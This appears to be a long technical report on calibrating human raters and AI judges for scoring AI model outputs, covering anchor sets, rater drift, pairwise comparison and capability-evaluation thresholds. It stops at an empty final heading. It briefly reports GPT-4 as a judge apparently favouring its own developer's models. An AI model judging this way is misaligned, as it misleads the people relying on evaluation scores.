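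*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review and found that the training improves accuracy, though the improvement depends on how researchers measure accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which reflects how well a rater's scores follow the differences between better and worse performances. A rater could improve on this measure and still score every performance a point too high, so the finding is only indirect evidence that training prevents drift in severity.

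*Rater training* describes an experiment that tested the components of training separately and used a more demanding control group than earlier studies. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. Instruction in the scoring standard made raters agree more with each other but did not make them more accurate than the control group, so better agreement after a workshop isn't enough to show that the workshop worked. An evaluator with two hours for training should spend most of that time on practice ratings with feedback rather than a presentation about the rubric.

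Training doesn't always help. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* reports a randomized trial with 47 surgeons in which frame-of-reference training had no significant effect on assessments of trainees' suturing and knot-tying. Experienced surgeons may already share a standard for such basic skills, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

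Raters don't seem to need to train in a group. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 essay raters to train at their own pace or in a group with an expert, and then had them all score the same 50 essays. The two methods were about equally effective, though Raczynski had expected group training to work better. This is convenient when the specialists evaluating an AI model work in different cities. However, the experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show how much either method helped.

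### Calibration rounds for AI outputs in 2026

Two panels that scored AI conversations in 2026 held calibration rounds with very different results. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), reviewers scored chatbot responses to people seeking counselling, to find those that might lead users to rely on the chatbot instead of thinking and coping for themselves. Three clinical experts wrote the scoring manual and agreed on reference scores. Seven graduate trainees each scored about 400 items, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then scored 400 more.

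Average agreement with the experts rose from 74.2% to 78.8% among the six reviewers whom Badawi and colleagues kept, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. Individual gains ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 points. The seventh reviewer's agreement fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the researchers dropped that person. With all seven included, the average gain is 3.8 points.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the workshop. There was no control group, and the two rounds used different material, so practice or an easier second set could also have raised agreement. On six of the 20 attributes, Badawi and colleagues counted certain neighbouring scores as a match, which makes the percentages higher than they would be for exact agreement. Both rounds also took place before the main scoring, so they provide no evidence of whether the reviewers kept to the standard afterwards.

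The 218 hours of human work cost $10,528. Expert calibration and the manual accounted for $2,500 and reviewer training for $1,500, so 38% of the money went to setting and teaching the standard. Much of that cost is fixed, so it would be hard to justify for a few dozen outputs unless the project reused the manual for later models.

The other panel, described in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), rated recordings of a customer-support voice agent. Three contractors who were new to the product scored five recordings on eight criteria, then discussed their disagreements with a moderator and agreed on how to interpret the rubric. They went straight on to the main set of 209 recordings, with descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5 in view.

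The raters still used the scale very differently. Their average scores for speech clarity ranged from 3.74 to 4.85, and for audio clarity from 3.66 to 4.78. On every criterion, agreement corrected for chance was between −0.15 and 0.08, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

A ceiling effect can't fully explain these low figures, although Sayyad and colleagues attribute them to one because scores averaged above 4 on six of the eight criteria. All three raters were within one point of each other on only 51% of recordings for speech clarity, and on just 18% for the audio quality of interruptions, where the average score of 3.20 left room for higher scores. Adjusting for severity wouldn't have solved the problem, because the raters' rankings of the recordings for speech clarity were almost unrelated.

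Five recordings were probably too few for eight criteria, especially if most deserved high scores. The raters also didn't score a second practice set after the meeting. Doing so could have revealed the remaining disagreement before they began the main set.

A rubric that gives raters a procedure may need less discussion. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, measured how often chatbots offer comfort in place of the help a user asked for. Raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence and judge what remains. The response scores 0 or 1 for this fault if the remainder is a complete answer, 2 if it is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing is left.

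Ariel and Laban calibrated on ten shared responses and then scored 4,134, in batches of at most 20, without knowing which model had written each one. Two outside raters, recruited online, later scored 191 of the responses. Their average scores agreed well with Ariel and Laban's (weighted kappa 0.82). Text responses are easier to reread than recordings, so the clearer instructions may not be the only reason for the better result.

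### Building an anchor set for long outputs

An evaluator scoring AI-written research plans from 1 to 5 could use 20 anchors, four for each score. At each score, two could be short and two long, in different styles, so that raters don't learn to treat length or polish as quality. A fluent ten-page plan with a fatal flaw belongs among the 2s, and a blunt one-page plan that would work belongs among the 4s. Each anchor needs a note explaining why it didn't score one point higher or lower.

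The evaluator also needs scored outputs whose scores raters never see. Twenty could serve as a qualifying test and 32 as hidden checks, for a total of 72. If three experts each spend 20 minutes on every plan, range-finding takes 72 hours of expert time. A small team could begin with two anchors per score and a shorter qualifying test, but it should keep the hidden checks, because without them it can't tell whether the rest of the process is working.

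Borderline outputs are useful in training, where someone can explain the decision, but they make poor hidden checks. A rater who gives a 3 to a plan that the experts narrowly decided was a 4 hasn't necessarily drifted. In the writing test described by McCaffrey and colleagues, staff sometimes moved such papers from the hidden checks to the training materials.

Examples of poor work can be hard to find when current models rarely produce any, but evaluators can create them by deliberately damaging good outputs. To test an AI judge, Sayyad and colleagues distorted eight recordings by cutting off the loudest parts of the sound. The human panel's average score for audio clarity fell by at least a point on all eight. For a research plan, an evaluator could remove the control group or make the sample far too small. The evaluator then knows exactly what is wrong, though inserted errors may be easier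 to spot than those a model makes.

The top score needs both a description and an example. Without the description, raters may give a 5 to anything as good as the example and have no way to recognize something better. The example helps keep raters from each imagining a different standard. "An experienced researcher would carry out this plan without changes" is a better description than "outstanding" because it doesn't depend on what else the rater has read that day.

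### How anchors fail

Raters can memorize anchor responses that are reused as hidden checks. Essays become hard to tell apart after a few hundred, but a specialist will probably remember an unusual plan for a malaria vaccine trial and the score it received. The specialist can then give the agreed score on every hidden check while drifting on everything else. To test for this, an evaluator can add some new checks to each session and compare the rater's accuracy on old and new ones. If the rater is much more accurate on the old checks, memory is a likely reason. Using each hidden check only once or twice per rater reduces the problem but requires a steady supply of new checks.

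Anchors also become outdated as models change. Suppose an evaluator built a set when models often invented references, and the low-scoring anchors all contain that fault. A newer model cites real papers but misstates their findings. Raters trained on the old set check only that the references exist. They still score the hidden checks accurately, because the new fault doesn't appear in them. Agreement between raters on new outputs is a better indicator. If it falls while accuracy on the hidden checks stays high, the anchors may no longer represent what raters are reading.

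Student writing changes too, and McCaffrey and colleagues advise removing outdated examples. Staff on the writing test review statistics for their examples every three months. AI models can change more in that time than student essays do, so it would be safer to review the anchors with every new model. Before a session, the experts could read about ten outputs from the new model and look for faults that the anchors don't cover.

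When many raters miss the agreed score on a hidden check, either the check is unclear or the raters have drifted together. An evaluator who automatically discards such checks would lose the evidence of shared drift. On the writing test, an expert rereads each flagged paper, and poor statistics alone aren't enough reason to remove it.

The hardest anchor response to obtain is one better than anything a model has produced, because it can't be picked from a collection of existing outputs. If the task is writing a plan, an expert could write a better one or spend several days improving the best one available. This works only while experts, given enough time, can still do better than the models. After that, the evaluator has no example of better work, only a description.

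### Adding new anchors while keeping the old scale

Replacing the whole set at once would break the link with earlier scores. The new anchors would define a new scale, and an 8 in June might not mean what it meant in March. To prevent this, the experts can score the new anchors together with some of the old ones, without seeing the old scores. As in trend rescoring, any shift in the old anchors' scores measures the experts' own drift:

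score on the old scale = June score + (old anchors' original mean − old anchors' June mean)

Suppose 12 old anchors on a ten-point scale originally had a mean score of 6.0, and the experts now give them a mean of 5.6. The experts have become 0.4 points stricter. A new anchor that they score 8.1 therefore belongs at 8.1 + 0.4 = 8.5 on the old scale.

If the differences between old and new scores on 12 responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction has a standard error of 0.5 / √12 = 0.14. If each new anchor set is linked only to the one before it, these errors accumulate, and the standard error reaches about 0.32 after five updates. Keeping a few of the original anchors in every update prevents most of this accumulation.

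A single correction works only if the experts' scores have shifted by about the same amount across the scale, so the evaluator should compare the low, middle and high anchors separately. Range-equalizing bias, for example, could lower the scores of strong anchors that are now rated alongside better responses, while leaving the scores of weak anchors almost unchanged.

When a new output is clearly better than the anchors for a 10, the evaluator can add an 11 without changing what a 10 means. Earlier scores from 1 to 9 remain valid, but the evaluator has to reread the old 10s because some may deserve an 11. In the earlier ceiling example, that would mean rereading 37% of version 2's answers, which is less work than rescoring them all.

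## Pairwise comparison and AI judges as alternatives

Anchor responses take experts a lot of time to build and go out of date as AI models improve. Two proposals would avoid the human rating scale. In pairwise comparison, a rater reads two outputs and chooses the better one without scoring either. The other proposal is to have an AI judge score the outputs, because a stored model, unlike a person, can stay exactly the same. The evidence on pairwise comparison comes mostly from exam marking and speech rating, and the largest study of severity in AI judges used student essays.

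### From choices to a scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out in the 1920s how to turn many such choices into a scale. Evaluators now usually use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952:

ln(odds that A beats B) = quality of A − quality of B

Bramley (2007) notes in *Paired Comparison Methods* that this has the same form as Rasch's original model, so quality is again measured in logits. Suppose raters compare two versions' answers to the same 100 questions and prefer version 2 in 73 cases. The odds are 73 to 27, or 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is 1.0, so version 2 is one logit better. If version 3 beats version 2 by the same margin, it is two logits better than version 1 and should beat it about 88% of the time.

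A rater's severity has no effect on these results. If the rater's impression of an output is its quality minus the rater's severity, plus noise, the difference between two impressions is:

(quality of A − severity + noise) − (quality of B − severity + noise) = quality of A − quality of B + difference in noise

In a pairwise comparison, a rater who would score two answers 5 and 6 makes the same choice as one who would score them 7 and 8. A change in severity between March and June also cancels out, as long as the rater reads both outputs in the same session. The rater in the earlier example, who had become half a point more lenient by June, would have been equally lenient towards both versions.

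Pairwise comparison also has no highest score, so a rater who would give two answers a 10 can still say which is better. But Bramley notes that an output that wins every comparison has no finite estimate, like one that gets only top scores in the Rasch model. Estimates based on near-certain wins are also imprecise. Winning 73 of 100 comparisons gives an estimated difference of 1.0 logits with a standard error of 0.2, while winning 99 gives 4.6 with a standard error of 1.0. If a new model nearly always beats an old one, the evaluator needs outputs of intermediate quality to measure the distance between them.

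### What does not cancel

Severity cancels out in a pairwise comparison only because it affects both outputs equally. A rater who knows which answer came from the newest model may favor it, so blinding is still necessary. A preference for long or polished answers can also favor one output, so it doesn't cancel out.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) added terms for such preferences to the Bradley-Terry model in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. They fitted it to GPT-4's choices on MT-Bench, so human preferences may differ. An extra standard deviation of length added 0.16 logits to an answer's score, enough for the longer of two equally good answers to win 54% of the time. GPT-4 also seemed to favor models from its own developer by 0.41 logits. That figure is less certain because it has no confidence interval and the full set of corrections moved those models up the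 ranking, whereas removing favoritism alone should move them down.

A term for length can also overcorrect. If better answers are longer because they cover more, the adjustment removes some of their real advantage.

Changing criteria can make totals misleading when an evaluator adds up results from different sessions. Within one session, the rater applies the same criteria to both outputs. But suppose version 2 beat version 1 in March because it was more fluent, and version 3 beat version 2 in June because it invented fewer references. Adding these results gives a two-logit total that mixes two standards. The evaluator can test for this by having raters compare some of version 3's answers directly with version 1's. If version 3 wins 60% of the time instead of the predicted 88%, the two sessions don't form a single scale.

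Fatigue makes differences between outputs look smaller. If a tired rater guesses on one pair in five, a win rate of 88% falls to 80%, and the estimated difference shrinks from 2.0 logits to 1.4. In the British exam studies that Bramley reviews, judges usually had between two and a half and five minutes to compare two candidates' complete work. Bramley calls the method tedious and questions whether anyone can take in enough of the work in that time. A hurried rater comparing two ten-page research plans might well choose the better-written one and miss a flaw in its method.

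The model also assumes that each choice is independent, but judges remember scripts they have already read. Some studies reduced this problem by never showing work from the same exam board in consecutive pairs. An AI evaluator could similarly space out the pairs that contain the same output.

### When both outputs are bad

A pairwise comparison can show that one laboratory protocol is better than another, but not whether either would work. This is a serious limitation in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where the question is often whether the model's help is good enough to matter.

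The exam studies had a similar problem. They found differences between exam boards on the comparison scale but had no way to convert them into marks, so nobody could tell whether a difference was large enough to move a grade boundary. Bramley considers this the most serious problem with the method in practice and attributes it to the design of the studies.

An evaluator can restore a fixed standard by including anchor responses among the outputs being compared. For example, experts might choose several research plans that they agree are barely acceptable. If a model's plans beat them 73% of the time, the model is on average one logit above that standard. The experts still have to choose anchors, but only for one or two levels of quality instead of every point on a scale.

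Katoch and colleagues propose combining comparisons and ordinary scores in one statistical model. The scores show whether outputs are good or bad in absolute terms. Unlike comparisons, they also depend on how severe each judge is, so the model needs a severity term for each judge.

### Linking sessions with old outputs

Raters can link sessions by comparing old outputs directly with new ones. If raters in a June session compare only June outputs, the session produces a separate scale with its own zero point.

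Exam boards have used this approach to carry standards from one year to the next. According to *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient*, comparisons of students' work were a key source of data for setting grade boundaries in three qualifications in autumn 2020. No More Marking's *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales* describes a network of comparisons meant to link schools and years. The network began in 2016 with 256 pupils, and the company has since assessed more than 2 million pieces of writing. Because the company runs the assessments, its account is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is accurate.

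Researchers at Ofqual, England's exams regulator, tested the accuracy of comparative judgment in *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025). In 17 exercises, examiners compared students' work from two test booklets that had no questions in common. The researchers used these comparisons to work out which marks on the two booklets were equivalent. Their results largely agreed with a statistical link based on more than 26,000 students in each subject.

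The booklets differed in difficulty by at most about 4% of the total marks, so the examiners had little to adjust for. Earlier studies that made similar checks had mixed results. Evaluators of AI models have an easier task when they can give every version the same questions.

### How many comparisons it takes

Pairwise comparison takes many comparisons to give each output a reliable score. *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 49 assessments in which a reliability of 0.70 took an average of 12 comparisons per text and 0.80 took 17. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies) analysed 101 datasets and found that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough. At 12 comparisons per output, scoring 200 outputs takes 1,200 comparisons, since each comparison covers two outputs.

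An evaluator who only wants to know which of two versions is better needs far fewer comparisons. If raters compare the two versions' answers to 100 questions, once per question, about 60 wins for one version would be hard to explain by chance. One method in the Ofqual study saves effort in the same way, by using more scripts and comparing each only once.

Bouwer and colleagues tested pairwise comparison against rating with benchmark texts, using 183 descriptions of a school written by primary pupils. Two students rated every text against five benchmarks, while two groups of six students compared the texts in pairs. The methods ranked the texts similarly, but the benchmark ratings bunched in the middle of the scale. Each student worked for about four hours, so the benchmark ratings took roughly 8 hours and each group's comparisons took 24.

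By contrast, Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload* reports Ofqual's finding that paired comparison could match the accuracy of double marking in significantly less time. The time required probably depends on how long the texts are and how many times raters have to read each one.

Repeated listening tests suggest that direct comparisons measure the difference between two systems more dependably than separate ratings do. Camp, Kenter and colleagues, in *MOS vs. AB* (2023), reran tests of synthetic speech within about a year. The original and repeated results correlated at 0.98 when listeners compared two systems directly, and at 0.84 when the difference was calculated from separate sets of ratings. The gap was less clear for rank correlations, whose confidence intervals overlapped.

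Camp and colleagues also found that the usual formulas gave standard errors that were too small, by a factor of about 1.7 for comparisons and 2.8 for ratings, because each listener had judged many samples. Similarly, 60 wins out of 100 from a single rater mainly show what that rater prefers.

Education researchers disagree about whether comparative judgement is ready for important decisions. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) object in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* that its use in high-stakes testing has grown despite relatively little research. Jones and Inglis (2023) reply in *The validity of comparative judgement* with findings on validity and reliability from a decade of studies. Comparing two versions of an AI model demands less of the method than grading individual students, because errors on single outputs partly average out.

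### Each version of an AI judge is a different rater

An AI judge can score thousands of outputs without tiring, but changing its version has much the same effect as replacing a human rater. Sunkavalli (2026) measured this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored every essay at least three times. Including further checks, the audit recorded 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

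The judges' correlations with human scores on the Portuguese essays were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, yet Sonnet's scores were 149 points lower on average. A developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would miss this difference.

Newer versions also scored the same essays differently:

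| Change of judge | Change in average score (0–1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a developer had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between March and June, equally good essays would have seemed 133 points worse. The changes had no consistent direction, so an evaluator can't assume that newer judges are stricter.

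Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement. Watching agreement would therefore have given some warning, but it doesn't show which way the scores moved or by how much. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest required about 100.

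### Keeping a judge unchanged

An evaluator can rerun a stored AI judge, whereas a human rater can't return in June to the standard they had in March. The judge can score outputs from both versions of a system on the same day, with no memory of earlier scores, so its severity doesn't change between them.

This works only if the evaluator controls the model. During the audit, the provider closed Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it had scored any of the English ones. A provider can also change what runs under an existing model name. An evaluator can avoid both problems by downloading a model's weights.

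The prompt also has to stay fixed. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models answer questions about hateful comments in the normal order and then in reverse order. Reversing the order made four of the models significantly less likely to report hatefulness. In the audit, rewording the English rubric changed which judges were strictest, though rewording the Portuguese one had little effect.

Random variation between runs is a smaller problem. Sunkavalli used a setting that adds some randomness to the answers, and turning it off removed 38% to 100% of the variation in repeated scores, depending on the judge. Averaging several runs removes most of the rest, but it doesn't correct for a judge's severity.

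### A frozen judge as a drift detector

The simplest way to use a frozen AI judge is to compare its scores with a human rater's over time. If the rater's scores rise and the judge's don't, the rater may have become more lenient.

Suppose the rater's mean goes from 7.2 in March to 8.0 in June, as before, while the frozen judge's mean goes from 6.5 to 6.8. The gap between them grows from 0.7 to 1.2 points. This increase has two possible sources:

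change in gap = change in the rater − change in the judge's average error

The last term has to stay even though the judge hasn't changed, because the judge's average error can change when the outputs do. If version 2's main improvement is something the judge doesn't detect, such as a better choice of control group, the judge will score version 2 too low, and the gap will grow even if the human rater hasn't drifted.

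AI judges' errors depend on what they are scoring. In the audit, some judges' severity relative to human scores differed between the Portuguese and English essays by as much as 0.84 standard deviations. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher towards strong essays than weak ones, while on another they tended to do the opposite. A frozen judge might therefore become stricter or more lenient, relative to people, as the models it scores improve.

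Sachdeva and Boudol found similar differences between questions. They used human ratings to fix how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was, then placed nine AI raters on that scale. All were more likely to report hatefulness than the median human. But relative to their own overall severity, they were generally stricter on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, and more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech".

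Using several AI judges doesn't guarantee a sound scale. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the AI ratings alone, the disordered thresholds were worst on the same three severe questions. This happened even though the models agreed well on the violence question (a coefficient of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement).

AI judges and people also find different cases difficult. Cong and colleagues compared the larger AI judges in their study with three human experts who had rated the same summaries. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.69 for estimated quality but only 0.09 for how difficult each judgement was. Across the full panels, AI judges had more trouble than people with consistency (whether a summary matches its source) and less with coherence. An AI judge used to detect drift may therefore be least reliable when a human rater starts to miss factual errors.

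The method is safer within a single session, where outputs from the same models arrive in random order. The judge's average error should then be about the same in the first and second halves, so a growing gap probably comes from the rater. However, detecting drift this way takes many outputs. Suppose a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the rater becomes half a point more lenient halfway through. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the evaluator needs:

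| Method | Outputs needed in each half |
|---|---|
| Human scores alone | 141 |
| With a judge that correlates at 0.5 | 106 |
| With a judge that correlates at 0.8 | 51 |

With a correlation of 0.5, about what Sunkavalli found for essays, the judge helps only a little. Having the rater score 32 earlier outputs again would help as much, if the differences between repeated scores have a standard deviation of one point. But the AI judge requires no extra human reading, which matters when each output takes a specialist 20 minutes.

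It is therefore reasonable to run a frozen judge on every output and, if the gap between its scores and the human rater's changes, have the rater rescore some old outputs. The rater shouldn't see the judge's scores, which could influence their own. Subtracting the change from the human scores would be a mistake, because it would add the judge's errors to them.

Replacing the human rater entirely is harder to justify. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each AI judge's average severity, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error came from disagreements about particular essays, which shifting every score by the same amount cannot correct. After this correction, one of the harshest judges still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark, if the human scores are taken as correct. Those scores came from essay-correction websites and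 contain errors, which may explain part of the disagreement.

A frozen judge will eventually become too weak to detect mistakes in newer models' outputs. Before retiring it, the evaluator can have the old and new judges score the same outputs and adjust for the difference. In Sunkavalli's simulations of the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, though a single attempt was typically off by about 7 points.

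## Human scoring in capability evaluations

Capability evaluations, which test how well a model can do a task, still rely on human scores, often from specialists who read work that took hours to produce. The published accounts of four such evaluations from 2025 and 2026 report who the raters were and how many scored each output, but none describes a check for rater drift.

### Four cases

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations and how people graded 220 of its tasks. Professionals in the relevant occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and one by a human expert. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

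According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, also from OpenAI, and an AI judge applies them. To check the judge, 186 of the physicians also decided whether individual answers met specific criteria.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a trial from an Anthropic system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Of seven developers, the institute listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

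The fourth case comes from the research organisation RAND. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with a small group of nonexpert human graders.

In the table below, "not reported" means the account doesn't mention a step, though the evaluators may have taken it. The HealthBench column describes the physicians' check of the AI judge, and the Anthropic column is based on the institute's summary.

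| | GDPval | HealthBench | Anthropic trial | RAND nonexperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three per output; total not reported | 186 physicians | Deloitte; number not reported | Three for essays, three for biology answers |
| Blinding | Model names removed, style unchanged | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Share scored by two or more people | All | All (median two) | Not reported | No essays, all biology answers |
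| Anchor responses | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Eight training essays with agreed scores; none for biology |
| Drift checks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No hidden checks |
| Published | Win rates, agreement, 220 tasks | Individual judgments with anonymous rater codes | Outline of the method | Error rates, code, detailed account of the grading |

RAND's column has the most definite answers because Dev and colleagues filled in a published checklist for studies that compare people with AI. The checklist explicitly covers training, item order and quality checks, so readers can tell when a precaution was not taken.

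Blinding in GDPval was only partial because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files but left the work unchanged. Grok occasionally called itself Grok, Claude often wrote in the first person, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

Pairs of human graders in GDPval agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. They agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from the human expert's, so human grading may become noisier as models improve. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost its comparison, they rated the model's version better 23% of the time. Their most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's, which a win rate would not show.

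### What HealthBench's raw judgments show

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses individual judgments published by OpenAI to study where disagreement came from. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the 60,896 judgments, while differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%.

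Differences in leniency mostly average out across 186 physicians, but the 2.4% figure is less reassuring for a small panel. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in how often a physician says an answer meets a criterion. If one randomly chosen physician graded version 1 of a model and another graded version 2, the difference in leniency alone would have a standard deviation of about 9 points.

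The other 81.8% of the variation combines disagreement about particular cases with changes in a physician's judgment between occasions. Any drift would be partly hidden in this remainder, and separating it would require knowing when physicians made each judgment or having them grade some answers twice.

The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. Evaluators may therefore be able to prevent some disagreement by supplying the missing context.

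### RAND's comparison of AI and human graders

Dev and colleagues used four sets of work that people had already scored: student essays, answers to specialised biology questions, logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. They measured each grader's average distance from the existing scores as a percentage of the scale. The AI judge in this table is GPT-4.1 with a single prompt containing the whole rubric:

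| Work | Human scores used as the standard | AI judge's error | Nonexperts' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Two or three graders per essay | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Biology answers | Average of three biologists | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| DNA-ordering logs | One of three biologists per log | 3.8% | Not tested |
| Harmful requests | Three people per response | 9.8% | Not tested |

More elaborate methods did not reliably help. Splitting the rubric for harmful requests into weighted criteria raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5%. Having a model rewrite the rubric raised it to 43.6%.

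The comparison with human graders is weaker evidence. Dev and colleagues call this part of the study a small pilot and recommend larger samples. After they adjusted for differences between individual graders, the AI judge's advantage was 3 percentage points on essays and a statistically insignificant 1.5 points on biology. The biology advantage was 5.3 points before the adjustment, which suggests that the three nonexperts differed considerably in accuracy.

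The human graders also worked under conditions that could hide drift. They scored 47 or 48 items in a fixed order over four or five hours. In the biology test, all three graders read the same items in the same order, so fatigue would have affected the same answers for everyone.

Grading 47 essays took one person five hours and cost $300, while the AI judge, GPT-4.1, took 10 seconds and cost $0.19. But the AI judge's low error on DNA-ordering logs is measured against the biologists' scores. That 3.8% error is about 0.23 points on the 0–6 scale, so a half-point drift in a biologist's scoring would be more than twice as large.

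### Expert ratings of a programming tutor

In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues took more precautions with their raters. They studied 249 exchanges between students in a C++ course and CodeHelp, an AI tutor that gives debugging help without revealing the solution. Two experts scored every answer on five criteria.

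The experts first studied benchmark examples, scored 20 exchanges and met to resolve disagreements. They checked in again halfway through. Shin and colleagues then fitted a many-facet Rasch model and estimated the experts' severities at −0.036 and +0.036 logits, a difference that changes the chance of meeting a criterion by at most 1.8 percentage points.

The experts were similarly severe, but their agreement on individual answers, corrected for chance, was only low to moderate. The model couldn't detect drift because it gave each expert a single severity for the whole study instead of one before and one after the midpoint check-in.

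The results for the criteria are harder to interpret:

| Criterion | Share of answers that met it (expert 1, expert 2) | Model's baseline estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the student's mistake | 53%, 51% | 19% |
| Locates the mistake | 54%, 48% | 18% |
| Offers relevant guidance | 41%, 39% | 50% |
| Guidance is accurate | 89%, 88% | 82% |
| Next steps are correct | 83%, 87% | 81% |

Shin and colleagues conclude from the model that the tutor's main weakness is diagnosing mistakes, but in the raw scores, offering guidance had the lowest rate. Adjusting for severity can't explain this discrepancy, because both experts scored every answer on every criterion. The model's baseline is a student who gave the tutor too little information, but enough information would raise the estimates by only 4 to 8 points. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the small difference in severity between the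 experts is a safer finding than the ranking of the criteria.

### A half-point shift at a fixed threshold

Some evaluations lead directly to decisions about safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. An outside review by MCNAIR found that the decision depended mostly on how the model performed in tests run by experts and non-experts.

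Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), partly on the grounds that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold. Such a comparison can show that the newer model is no more dangerous, but if the first decision was wrong, the second may be too.

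Neither decision depended on a single average score, but a simpler example shows the effect of drift. Suppose a developer adds safeguards if experts give a model's plans an average score of at least 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. A new model's plans would average 3.2 by the standard used when the developer set the threshold, but the expert who scores them has since become half a point stricter. If the expert scores 50 plans and the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average is 1 / √50 ≈ 0.14.

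| | Standard unchanged | Half a point stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected average | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chance that the average reaches 3.0 | 92% | 2% |

With an average of 2.7, the 95% interval runs from 2.42 to 2.98, entirely below the threshold. The developer would be confident in the wrong decision, and scoring 200 plans instead of 50 would only make the interval narrower.

Anchor responses can reveal the problem. If the expert also scores 32 of them and rates them half a point too low on average, the corrected average is 3.2. The correction has its own standard error of 1 / √32 = 0.18, so the interval widens to between 2.76 and 3.64, and the developer can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold. When the capability is dangerous, it makes sense to withhold the extra safeguards only if the whole corrected interval is below the threshold.

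Thresholds for single answers are also sensitive to rater drift. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of 30 criteria. If a judge becomes slightly stricter about one criterion, an answer that met 10 can drop to 9 and lose all its credit.

### Why it helps to score both versions together

The same half-point shift does not affect the comparison when the expert scores both versions in the same period. Last year's version scored 2.9 under the original standard, and the stricter expert would give it 2.4 this year.

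| Comparison | Calculation | Result | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New score with the threshold | 2.7 − 3.0 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| New score with last year's score | 2.7 − 2.9 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Both versions scored this year | 2.7 − 2.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

If rater drift has shifted this year's scores for both versions by the same half point, the difference between those scores is unaffected.

GDPval has a similar protection because graders compare each model's work with a human expert's. Changing the judge can still make new results incomparable with earlier ones. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaced the human graders with an AI judge on GDPval tasks. When it tried three AI judges, each pair gave the same verdict only 72% to 77% of the time. Its win rates can't simply be treated as a continuation of the human-graded ones.

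Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that once AI systems beat the human expert's work too often, work from stronger models should replace it as the baseline. To keep the results comparable, graders would have to compare some of the old baseline work with the new.

### A protocol for 200 outputs and four raters

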